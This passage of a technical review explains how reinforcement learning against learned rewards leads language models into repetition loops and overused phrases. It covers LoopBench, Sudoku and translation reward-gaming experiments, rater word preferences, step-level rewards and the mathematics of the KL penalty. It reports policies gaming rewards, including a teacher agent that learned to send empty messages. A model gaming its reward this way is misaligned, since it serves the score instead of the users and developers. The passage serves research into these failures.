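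Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another set of walks, every path at the hub was equally likely, and a wrong one led back to the start. The model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next, and the most probable path stayed the same 80.46% of the time. Greedy decoding kept repeating the same wrong choices and reached the goal in 44.43% of runs. With some randomness, success rose to about 99%. Randomness helped less when the choice was hard. In a version of the harder task with some exploration in the training walks, responses at temperature 1 still averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

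Self-reinforcement adds to both mechanisms, and very little repetitive training data is enough to produce it. When 1 training walk in 1,000 was a pure loop, the model's probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, it stayed roughly flat. This fits the training-data explanation well, though a graph with five paths is much simpler than a mathematics problem.

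*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test meant to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks ask for long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of digits, and four ask for step-by-step logic, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In a numerical loop, the model repeats digits for more than 500 tokens, which no problem requires. In a statement loop, it repeats sentences.

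Numerical loops appeared in 14% to 25% of responses from models without reasoning training and in 9% to 30% from open reasoning models. Statement loops stayed below 3% in the models without reasoning training but ranged from 4% to 45% in the reasoning models. Two leading closed models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped in about 5% to 7% of responses, nearly always repeating digits. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens during generation, so these rates are, if anything, too low.

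Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's figures partly reconcile the two findings. Among the distilled Qwen models, the total looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the newer Qwen3 family, it stayed near 30% at every size, and another 8-billion-parameter model had a rate of 15%. Larger size seems to reduce looping within some families, but how developers trained the model matters more.

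A statement loop usually begins when the model can't make further progress. It uses words such as "Wait" and "But" more and more often, and rephrases the same point before repeating itself verbatim. The model then attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and the last hundred or so tokens. Once those recent tokens are all copies, they make another copy more likely. A detector using the model's internal activations predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but it also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses.

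A model can stay stuck even after it stops copying its own text verbatim. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports edits to a model's internals that removed most exact loops. On difficult factual questions, the larger models then corrected themselves endlessly, in one case generating thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode. Edits that suppress repetition could not supply the missing title.

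### What a learned reward has to work with

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy already produces sometimes, and this includes loops. Suppose the reference model loops in 2% of responses. With 16 responses per prompt, about 28% of groups will contain at least one loop. If the reward model scores that loop above the group's mean, training reinforces all of its tokens, including the few that led into it. Those few matter most because, once a loop starts, self-reinforcement keeps it going. The later copies were already close to certain under the reference model, which also affects the size of their KL penalty.

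A loop alone therefore does not prove that a policy has gamed its reward. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes models fine-tuned without any reward to write literary reviews by imitating examples that included reasoning. Of their 4,007 failed responses, 88.6% contained loops. Phi-4-reasoning, a distilled model, looped in 43% of its responses under greedy decoding on the AIME tests, and a version given a light round of reinforcement learning looped in 45%. Someone who tested only the second model could easily have blamed the reward for the loops.

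Starting models also differ in how readily they loop, as the medical question-answering runs with Llama and Qwen suggested. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that, at default settings, Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of ordinary prose prompts and the newer Qwen3-4B on none. On prompts for structured output, Llama looped on 16% and Qwen on 21%.

Comparing a policy with the reference model is informative only if the conditions match. Looping depends heavily on temperature, and also on problem difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest AIME problems and 13% of the easiest. A policy that has learned to write longer answers also has more chances to fall into a loop, even if its reward neither favors nor penalizes repetition.

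Self-reinforcement cannot explain phrases that recur across separate conversations, because it depends on text already in the model's context, which does not include its answers to other people.

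## How learned rewards come to score repetition highly

A phrase that recurs across separate conversations must come from the policy's weights, and training on a learned reward can put it there. Such training can also allow loops to become more common, even when the reference model already produced some. In both cases, the reward model scores repetitive text too highly.

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used models small enough to control to show how learned rewards come to score bad patterns highly. This can happen because people mislabelled the examples that contain the pattern, because the pattern happens to accompany good examples, or because the data contain too few examples of it for the reward model to learn from. In each experiment they used a reward model, usually one they had trained themselves, to train a text generator with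 reinforcement learning and a KL penalty.

Several of the experiments use Sudoku because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. Pang and colleagues wrote out the 81 cells row by row as text, gave the generator the first 36 to 80, and had it write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid.

### Mislabelled examples

Researchers trained one classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. They had deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, or 0.05% of the data, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. This imitates a rater who gets one kind of text wrong every time, such as someone who marks every long paragraph as persuasive.

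The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. The test could hardly have revealed this, because a test set of 50,000 grids would contain about 25 of the planted grids, and these carried the same wrong label, so accepting them counted as correct.

A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted ones, solved 74.7% of the puzzles. After reinforcement learning against the classifier, about 85% of outputs ended in 7. The average reward passed 0.8, which should have meant more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true figure stayed below 15%. Both generators depended on the same flawed labels, but imitation copies an error about as often as it occurs in the data, here once in 1,000 positive examples, while reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best.

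The classifier rejected all 1,000 invalid grids tested that ended in 7 but had fewer than 81 cells, so its error was also narrower than treating every grid ending in 7 as valid. Testing the reward model only on short fragments would not have revealed this error.

### Accidental correlations

A reward model can score a pattern highly even if every label is correct. Pang and colleagues trained one on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the most serious errors, up to five in each. The model predicted whether each token lay outside the marked errors. The experts had judged 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") to be free of error, which is reasonable because an ellipsis is rarely among the most serious errors in a translation.

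The reward for a translation was the sum of its token scores, so an ellipsis added nearly a full point wherever it appeared. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three-quarters. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and did not exceed 21.0 in any run.

In other runs, the policy came to repeat other tokens. One policy used "conduct", writing that a newspaper in Ankara "has been able to conduct the military information". The word made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the data, and about 95% of its occurrences were error-free. Another policy began using "in accordance with" in many of its translations. These phrases recur across translations because a single use in each is enough to raise the reward, almost regardless of the source text. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing one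 such token would lead the policy to another, perhaps one that is harder to notice.

They also describe a reward that had learned to punish repetition, and that the generator exploited anyway. This classifier saw 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. The last nine cells of a valid grid are its bottom row, where every digit is different. Nine random digits are all different less than 0.1% of the time, so a repeated digit gave away 99.9% of the invalid grids. A classifier could reach 99.9% accuracy by checking the bottom row and ignoring the other eight, and 99.9% is what this one scored. The generator's outputs over the first 1,500 training steps were as follows:

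| Last nine digits | Grid | Outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some repeat | Invalid | 13,053 | 0.670 |
| All different | Invalid | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| All different | Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |

Avoiding a repeat added about 0.31 to the reward, and getting the whole grid right added a further 0.016. The generator avoided repeats, but 92.8% of its non-repeating outputs were wrong. A reward that treats repetition as the main sign of bad text can give high scores to text that is bad in other ways, and any penalty on repetition carries the same risk.

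### Text the raters never saw

Another Sudoku classifier was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, and 659 in 1,000 with other endings. It had not been trained to favour other endings, but it had no examples from which to learn to reject them. Reinforcement learning against this classifier raised the average reward above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid.

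Loops can enter a policy in the same way. BLEURT is an automatic metric trained on human ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations in its training data had a rep-3 above 0.4, so the raters had almost no loops to mark down. About 0.01% of the translations exceeded 180 tokens.

Pang and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward for a German-to-English model, then examined translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens. Human translations of these had an average rep-3 of 0.12. One of the policy's translations repeats "and then, you know" many times, yet its rep-3 is only 0.397. In the first 45,000 training steps, the policy's translations with a rep-3 above 0.4 had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those below 0.2. BLEURT and repetition then rose together as training continued. On the whole test set, the BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5,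 so the score alone would have suggested that training had succeeded.

The gap between 42.7 and 42.3 is too small to show that BLEURT scores repetition higher, especially as the two groups of translations came from different source sentences. It does show that repetition had little effect on the score. That may be enough for repetition to persist, because the policy started as a model trained to predict text, and such models readily fall into loops. If a repeated tail doesn't lower the reward, training doesn't push the policy to drop it. Scoring the same translations with and without their repeated tails would show whether the repetition raised the reward or only failed to lower it.

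Gaps in the data can also lead to very short outputs instead of repetition. In another experiment, the reward model scored whether a summary was faithful to a group of news articles, and the shortest summary in its data had seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer, so they contained almost nothing that could be false.

Pang and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur, and they don't estimate how often. Their Sudoku generators had only 43,000 parameters, and they chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation of the learned reward. One remedy they consider effective is to keep collecting human ratings of the policy's latest outputs, so that loops enter the data once the policy starts to produce them. This is expensive, particularly when the raters must be translators.

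### Do raters want the overused words?

Nobody wanted the extra ellipses, but words such as "delve" and "intricate" are less clearly errors, because the people who rate answers may like them.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had surged between 2020 and 2024 without a scientific reason. They kept 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. The 21 words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ordinary training data seemed an unlikely cause. Juzek and Ward also found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against commentators' suggestion that raters brought them from Nigerian English.

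A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 pointed to the later stages of training. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly harder than human abstracts for the base model to predict, but clearly easier for the chat version. Human feedback could explain this, though the chat version had also had supervised fine-tuning, and the abstracts differed in more than 21 words.

Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts for the same paper, one containing at least three of the words and one containing none. The participants showed no significant preference overall. In the half of the pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the words. They may already have associated "delve" with AI. Another weakness of the method is that the researchers had ChatGPT work randomly chosen words into each abstract, which could make the writing worse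 regardless of what people think of the words.

In the follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the raw and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts, without forcing words in. They then listed the words that the tuned version used more often. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the raw version's text to 51.4 in the tuned version's. Of the 814 words on the list, 813 were also more frequent in the tuned version's text than in the human originals.

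The tuned model then wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. Juzek and Ward scored each abstract on its use of the listed words, giving more weight to words that had increased more. After discarding every abstract that contained "delve" or another notorious AI word, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts on the same topic, matched them for length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The participants were 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South.

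In the 4,039 usable ratings, raters chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. When that abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out to raters, as "delve" had.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also report a highly significant result from a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but that result compares the average preference with zero, whereas no preference would be one half. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above one half. A slight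 preference is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it firmly. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that the paired abstracts may have differed in sentence structure or tone.

If the 52.4% preference is real, it corresponds under the Bradley-Terry formula to a reward difference of log(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.1. Someone reading through the ratings would be unlikely to notice an effect that small, but a reward model can learn it from enough comparisons.

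Whether that 0.1 is an error depends on why the raters prefer the words. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters, reading about unfamiliar subjects, may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. If so, their labels are systematically wrong, like those of the planted grids. But raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the raters may write and speak a little differently from many users. In that case the labels correctly record the raters' preferences, but the developers sampled the wrong people. The experiments can't separate these explanations. Juzek and Ward leave open whether developers should intervene, because the answer depends on whose taste a model ought to follow.

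### The single-response blind spot

Even if raters and users agreed that a phrase improves an answer, training on that preference could still spoil the model. The reason lies in what the training objective adds up. Without the KL penalty, it is

J = average of r(x, y) over prompts x and the policy's responses y.

The reward for each response doesn't depend on what the other responses contain, so a phrase that raises the score by 0.1 in the first answer also raises it by 0.1 in the thousandth.

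A phrase can become less valuable to readers as it becomes more common, while a reward model keeps scoring it the same. Suppose the phrase's benefit to an answer that contains it is 0.1 − 0.4p, where p is the share of answers that contain it. The average benefit across all answers is then p(0.1 − 0.4p), which is highest when one answer in eight has the phrase and turns negative beyond one in four. If raters saw the phrase only while it was rare, the reward model learns a fixed benefit of 0.1. The average reward from the phrase is then 0.1p, which is highest when every answer has it. At that point readers are worse off by 0.3 per answer than if the phrase never appeared, even though the reward model was accurate about every comparison in its data.

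New ratings help less with this problem than with loops. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt, and if both open with "Picture a lighthouse", the rater's choice doesn't show whether the opening is good or bad. Once nearly every answer has the phrase, almost no comparison can show that people are tired of it. Before that point, a rater who sees the phrase all day may start to mark it down, much as participants seem to have done with "delve". The reward model would then learn that the phrase is bad in any answer, including the few where it belongs, and still wouldn't learn that it is fine in moderation.

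Pang and colleagues note that the KL penalty also cannot enforce conditions on the set of all outputs. For example, a developer can't use it to require that no more than 5% of answers contain a given phrase.

Pang and colleagues also discuss a second network, called a discriminator, which partly avoids the blind spot by learning to tell the policy's outputs from human texts. Like a reward model, it reads one text at a time. But because it trains on large samples of both kinds, it can learn that an opening is common in the policy's outputs and almost absent from human texts, and give texts with that opening a lower score. If the policy stops using the opening, the discriminator's next update can remove the penalty. Training a text generator against a discriminator is notoriously difficult, and they expect it to remove only the bad outputs that are easy to identify.

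### Rewards for each step of reasoning

Policies have also exploited newer, more elaborate rewards through repetition. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final result, and is meant to show the policy where it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with two older process reward models. One predicts whether each step is correct, and the other is trained to rank steps against one another. These were the runs in which accuracy fell as repeat scores neared their maximum. In both, the reward rose quickly while the answers became very long.

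In one published example, the policy answers a question about how many residents of a town own a diamond ring, golf clubs, a garden spade and a bag of sweets. It defines the sets correctly and copies down the numbers, then repeatedly writes "Find the maximum and minimum values of f(x)", although the question contains no f(x).

Repetition probably scores highly because the rewards for each step are added together. The training program splits an answer into steps at blank lines, scores each step, and credits every token with the sum of the rewards that follow it. If a harmless line earns 0.9, ten such lines earn 9 and fifty earn 45. The policy can therefore raise its total by writing more lines, provided the scorer doesn't detect that they are copies.

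The replacement that Zhang and colleagues propose, conditional reward modelling, changes what a step can earn. The model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is where the solution first goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t)).

The reward for each step is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. The rewards for a whole solution add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that no step went wrong. Ten steps with a 1% risk of error each total −0.10, and fifty total −0.50. A policy trained with this reward scored 77.8% on the MATH500 test, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the two older rewards, and did not fall into repetition.

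The sign of the reward can't be the whole explanation, though. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the older models' scores, which also makes them negative, the answers got shorter and accuracy stayed at 71.4%. Shorter answers would be expected if every extra step lowers the total reward. But Zhang and colleagues report that answers also got shorter with a version of their own reward without the logarithm, 1 − h(t), which gives a positive reward for every step. They attribute the full method's success to the link between each step's reward and the final outcome.

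The older step-level rewards would have passed an ordinary test, such as picking the best of eight finished answers to each MATH500 problem. A reward model that judges steps separately reached 54.2% on that task, slightly ahead of the new method's 53.0%. The eight answers came from a model that had never trained against the reward, so few of them would have resembled the loops that reinforcement learning later produced. The Sudoku classifiers had the same weakness. They did extremely well on the data they were trained on but poorly on text from a policy trained to score highly on them.

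### Critiques and rubrics

A language-model judge will notice that a text repeats itself only if its instructions make repetition relevant to its judgment, even though it can read for meaning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and name the better one. A wrong choice earned 0. A right choice earned 1, plus a bonus if the critique matched a human's critique of the same pair, as judged by another language model.

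The researchers first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The policy responded by making a great many points. They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's, and gave the bonus when F1 exceeded 0.5. This should have discouraged extra points, but the policy came to repeat identical critiques under this set-up.

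A model could raise its F1 score by repeating a point that matches one of the human's. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, which earns no bonus. The model then adds four more copies of the matching point. If the judge counts each copy, five of eight points match, so precision rises to 0.63 and F1 to 0.56, which earns the bonus. The researchers' fix, an instruction to check for repeated arguments first, would prevent this.

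Removing the comparison with human critiques did not solve the repetition problem either. A model rewarded only for the right choice used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the model that also received the bonus used 4,436. The first relied heavily on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". These counts grow with the amount of text, so length may account for some of the gap. Still, the result makes sense, because with only two possible choices a model can often guess right whatever its critique says, and a reward that doesn't depend on the wording leaves it free to settle into a template. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, gave flawed critiques in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

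When Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories under a fixed rubric, n-gram repetition rose and stray words in other languages appeared in some stories. In one experiment, they used an incomplete standard, training each model for 200 steps on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

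Their alternative, Rubric Curriculum RL, makes two changes. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares the stories written for one prompt in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Each comparison must produce a winner, so the reward still separates stories when all of their absolute scores would be close to full marks. Second, training adds one rubric criterion every 100 steps and gives the new criterion half of the total weight. The target therefore changes at about the point where training on a single criterion starts to do harm.

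With a fixed rubric, the policy's entropy fell to 73% of its starting value, while under the new scheme it stayed at 93%. These were the win rates against the original model on FictionBench, a story-writing test with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| One criterion at a time, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons in pairs | 69.6% |
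| One criterion at a time, comparisons in pairs | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the gain came from the comparisons. Three professional annotators preferred the new policy's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of cases, so the improvement isn't just higher ratings from language-model judges.

When the judge compares two stories written for the same prompt, a stock image that appears in both gives neither an advantage, so the comparison doesn't penalize repetition across stories. High entropy is only weak evidence against such repetition, because a policy can vary most of its words and still put the same phrase in every story. The annotators also read stories in pairs, so their judgments don't establish whether the stories became more alike.

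### Confidence as a reward

A reward based on the policy's own confidence would be unusually easy to raise with loops. Such a reward might be the average log-probability that the policy gives to its own tokens, chosen on the theory that correct answers get higher probabilities. Self-reinforcement makes each copy of a sentence more predictable than the last, so a loop raises the average even without a flawed label or a gap in the data.

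The perplexities measured for GPT-2 in 2019 correspond to an average log-probability of about −0.4 per token for greedy text, most of which ended in loops, and −2.5 for human writing. A longer loop raises the average further, because the nearly certain copies make up a larger share of the text. Measuring confidence only on the final answer would remove this direct incentive, since a response that loops until the length limit never reaches a final answer.

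## How optimisation amplifies a small reward error, and why the KL penalty can miss it

The reward errors behind repetition can be small. The raters' possible preference for overused words amounts to a score difference of only about 0.1. Yet a phrase that starts out rare can end up in most of a policy's responses. The training objective explains much of this growth, and also why the KL penalty sometimes offers little protection.

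### The optimum of the training objective

For a single prompt, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model as before, the objective with the KL penalty is

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

summed over all possible responses, whose probabilities must add up to 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise J. The derivative of J with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

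r(y) − β · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by the exponential of the reward divided by β.

Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect. In practice, they treat frequent repetition as one sign of this collapse.

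Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

An error that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, where a reward model can give the wrong scores without doing harm as long as it ranks responses correctly. The errors that matter favour one kind of response over another. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

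Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of the reference model's responses, and the reward model adds a bonus to every response that contains it. Responses with and without the phrase otherwise score alike. The bonus then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(bonus/β). The last column gives the KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

| Bonus | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the phrase | KL per response |
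|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 turns an occasional phrase into a nearly universal one. Dividing β by ten also makes a phrase nearly universal when its bonus is 0.1, the size the word-preference experiment suggests. Whether a model overuses a phrase that raters slightly prefer therefore depends heavily on β, which developers choose for other reasons.

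In the third row, the average penalty is 0.1 × 6.4 = 0.64, while the phrase adds 0.96 to the average reward, so the policy still gains about 0.31. Even if every response contained the phrase, the penalty for it could not exceed 0.69, because the penalty for a phrase with reference probability q is at most β · log(1/q). This limit grows only logarithmically as the phrase gets rarer, so rarity gives little protection. A phrase ten times rarer would add at most 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, or 0.23 to the penalty.

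The penalty does preserve variety in the rest of the response. Among responses that contain the phrase, relative probabilities stay the same as under the reference model, except where rewards differ for other reasons. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few outputs. That is correct, but a policy can give every response some probability and still put the same phrase in 96% of otherwise varied responses.

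The ratio formula also implies that two responses with the same reward keep their relative probability from the reference model, whatever the value of β. So if a reward model scores loops no differently from other responses, the optimum has as many loops as the reference model, and a larger β can't reduce them. This fits the finding by Pang and colleagues that repetition in translation persisted even at a large β.

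All this describes the end of an ideal training run. Real runs stop earlier, and a neural network can't represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that this limit on what a network can represent can make collapse worse when β is small. A network that cannot spread its probability over exactly the valid answers may come closer to the target by concentrating on one answer it can produce reliably.

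### How a few samples start the climb

A phrase has to appear in the policy's samples before training can reinforce it. If 0.1% of responses contain the phrase, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses will include it. But a run like that of Baldo and colleagues, with 200 steps of 512 responses, would produce about 100 examples even if the phrase never became more common.

In the original version of GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. When responses are otherwise tied, this division gives even a tiny reward error a large effect. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, but one contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly favours, adding 0.5 to its reward. The group's mean rises by 0.03 and its standard deviation is 0.12, so the response with the phrase gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. If the bonus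 were only 0.05, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation would all be ten times smaller, and the advantages would be the same.

As the phrase spreads, its effect on the advantages changes. When 4 of 16 responses contain it, those four each get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. When 15 of 16 contain it, each of the 15 gets only +0.26, but the one without it gets −3.87, so training now strongly discourages leaving the phrase out. In most real groups, the responses also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect. If these differences give the rewards a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.5 adds only about 0.5 to the advantage. The distortion should be worst on prompts where all the responses are about equally good.

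The KL penalty is zero at first, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and the log ratio is zero. With β = 0.1, once the phrase has gone from 0.1% to 1% of responses, each response that contains it incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. At 13% the penalty is about 0.49. Responses without the phrase are by then slightly rarer than under the reference model, so the KL term adds about 0.01 to their reward. Together, these two effects cancel the bonus of 0.5, and the phrase stops spreading. With a bonus of 1.0, it spreads to 96% of responses before it stops. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar general point, that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it.

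### Why loops are cheap

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out. Training programs usually apply the penalty at each token too, although the reward model's score arrives only at the end, a scheme that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The penalty for a token that the policy is sure to write is −log of its probability under the reference model, given the text so far, which in a loop includes the earlier copies.

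In an example with invented numbers, a policy writes a particular 10-token phrase with near certainty. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.1, so the first copy adds −10 × log 0.1, or about 23 nats, to the KL divergence. As the phrase repeats, self-reinforcement soon raises the reference model's probability for each token to 0.95, so another copy adds −10 × log 0.95, or about 0.5 nats.

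If the KL divergence added per copy dropped right after the first copy, fifty copies would add about 48 nats, compared with 1,150 for fifty different phrases written with the same certainty. With β = 0.1, the penalty for each further copy would be only 0.05. Continuing the loop would therefore increase the total reward whenever each copy raised the learned reward by more than 0.05.

Ordinary text incurs no KL penalty if the policy samples it just as the reference model would, so the penalty doesn't favour loops over normal writing. It only weakly discourages loops when something else favours them, such as a reward that adds up over steps. The figure of 23 nats can also overstate the penalty for starting a loop, because a policy could sample a sentence in the usual way, with no penalty, and then be penalised only for making the first few repeats more likely.

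*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning, gives a bound that makes the same point. If the reference distribution puts probability p on tokens that continue a repeated pattern, and the KL divergence at that position is D, then the policy's probability of continuing is at most

p + √(D/2)

If the reference model continues a pattern with probability p = 0.01, a policy whose KL divergence from it is D = 0.02 can continue the pattern at most 11% of the time. But if p = 0.95, the policy can continue it 95% of the time even when D is zero, so keeping the policy close to the reference model prevents a loop only where the reference model would not loop itself.

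### Simple behaviour and predictive models

People almost never write the same sentence twenty times, so a policy that stayed close to human writing would not loop. The KL penalty only keeps the policy close to a model of human writing, which is a weaker guarantee. Training to predict text heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to things people write, but does much less to stop it from giving a little probability to things they never write. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) notes that people and a policy can both have a small KL divergence from the same model while the policy's divergence from people is infinite.

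The main theorem concerns an idealised reference model based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that averages over every computable way of predicting a sequence. A predictor that takes n bits to write as a program gets a starting weight of 2^(−n), so simpler predictors start with more weight. Any predictor in the average can be modified by adding an instruction to switch to pursuing high reward the first time a certain event happens.

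If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program has about a millionth of the original's weight. Until the event occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can tell them apart. When it does occur, at least a millionth of the model's probability is on reward-seeking behaviour. A policy can adopt that behaviour for at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. In general,

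KL ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d bits

K(U) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest programs for computing the reward and for recognising the event. K(v) is the length needed to specify v, a number that sets the target reward, and d is a small constant. The limit covers everything the policy does afterwards, so it is the same whether the behaviour lasts for a hundred tokens or a million.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. No real network performs Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. The policy must also be able to find near-optimal behaviour, and the result is worrying only if near-optimal reward means bad behaviour. The theorem does not cover repetition specifically, but the argument should extend to any behaviour with a short description, such as "write the last sentence again".

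In the second half of the paper, Cohen and colleagues test part of the argument using a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. A small network trained with PPO wrote the teacher's lines. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

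They first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty made no difference, or, with a stronger penalty, training made no progress. They then built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as a neutral 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many of them fit in an episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line breaks, which made room for more turns. The first few empty replies used most of the budget, but later ones added little KL because Mixtral gave them high probability after seeing the earlier ones. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher could establish the pattern only some of the time.

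This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of loops that incur little KL penalty. As predicted, the penalty is high at first and very small afterwards. But an empty turn is unusually simple to repeat, and the evidence comes from six usable training runs in one artificial task. It would be easy to run a test with copied sentences on any policy that loops, comparing the KL penalty for the first copy with that for the tenth.

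The researchers also doubled the episode length without changing the total KL budget, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL, because the average per token falls as a loop that adds little KL gets longer.

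The KL budgets were small by ordinary standards, yet GPT-3.5 judged the untrained Mixtral to be the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way even that often.

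In theory, a more cautious reference model would solve the problem. It would give each action the lowest probability that any of many plausible models of human behaviour assigns, and request help from a person when too little probability remains. If one of those plausible models gave endless silence zero probability, a policy that gave it any probability would incur an infinite KL penalty. Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference model for language at a practical scale.

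### What happens when optimisation goes too far

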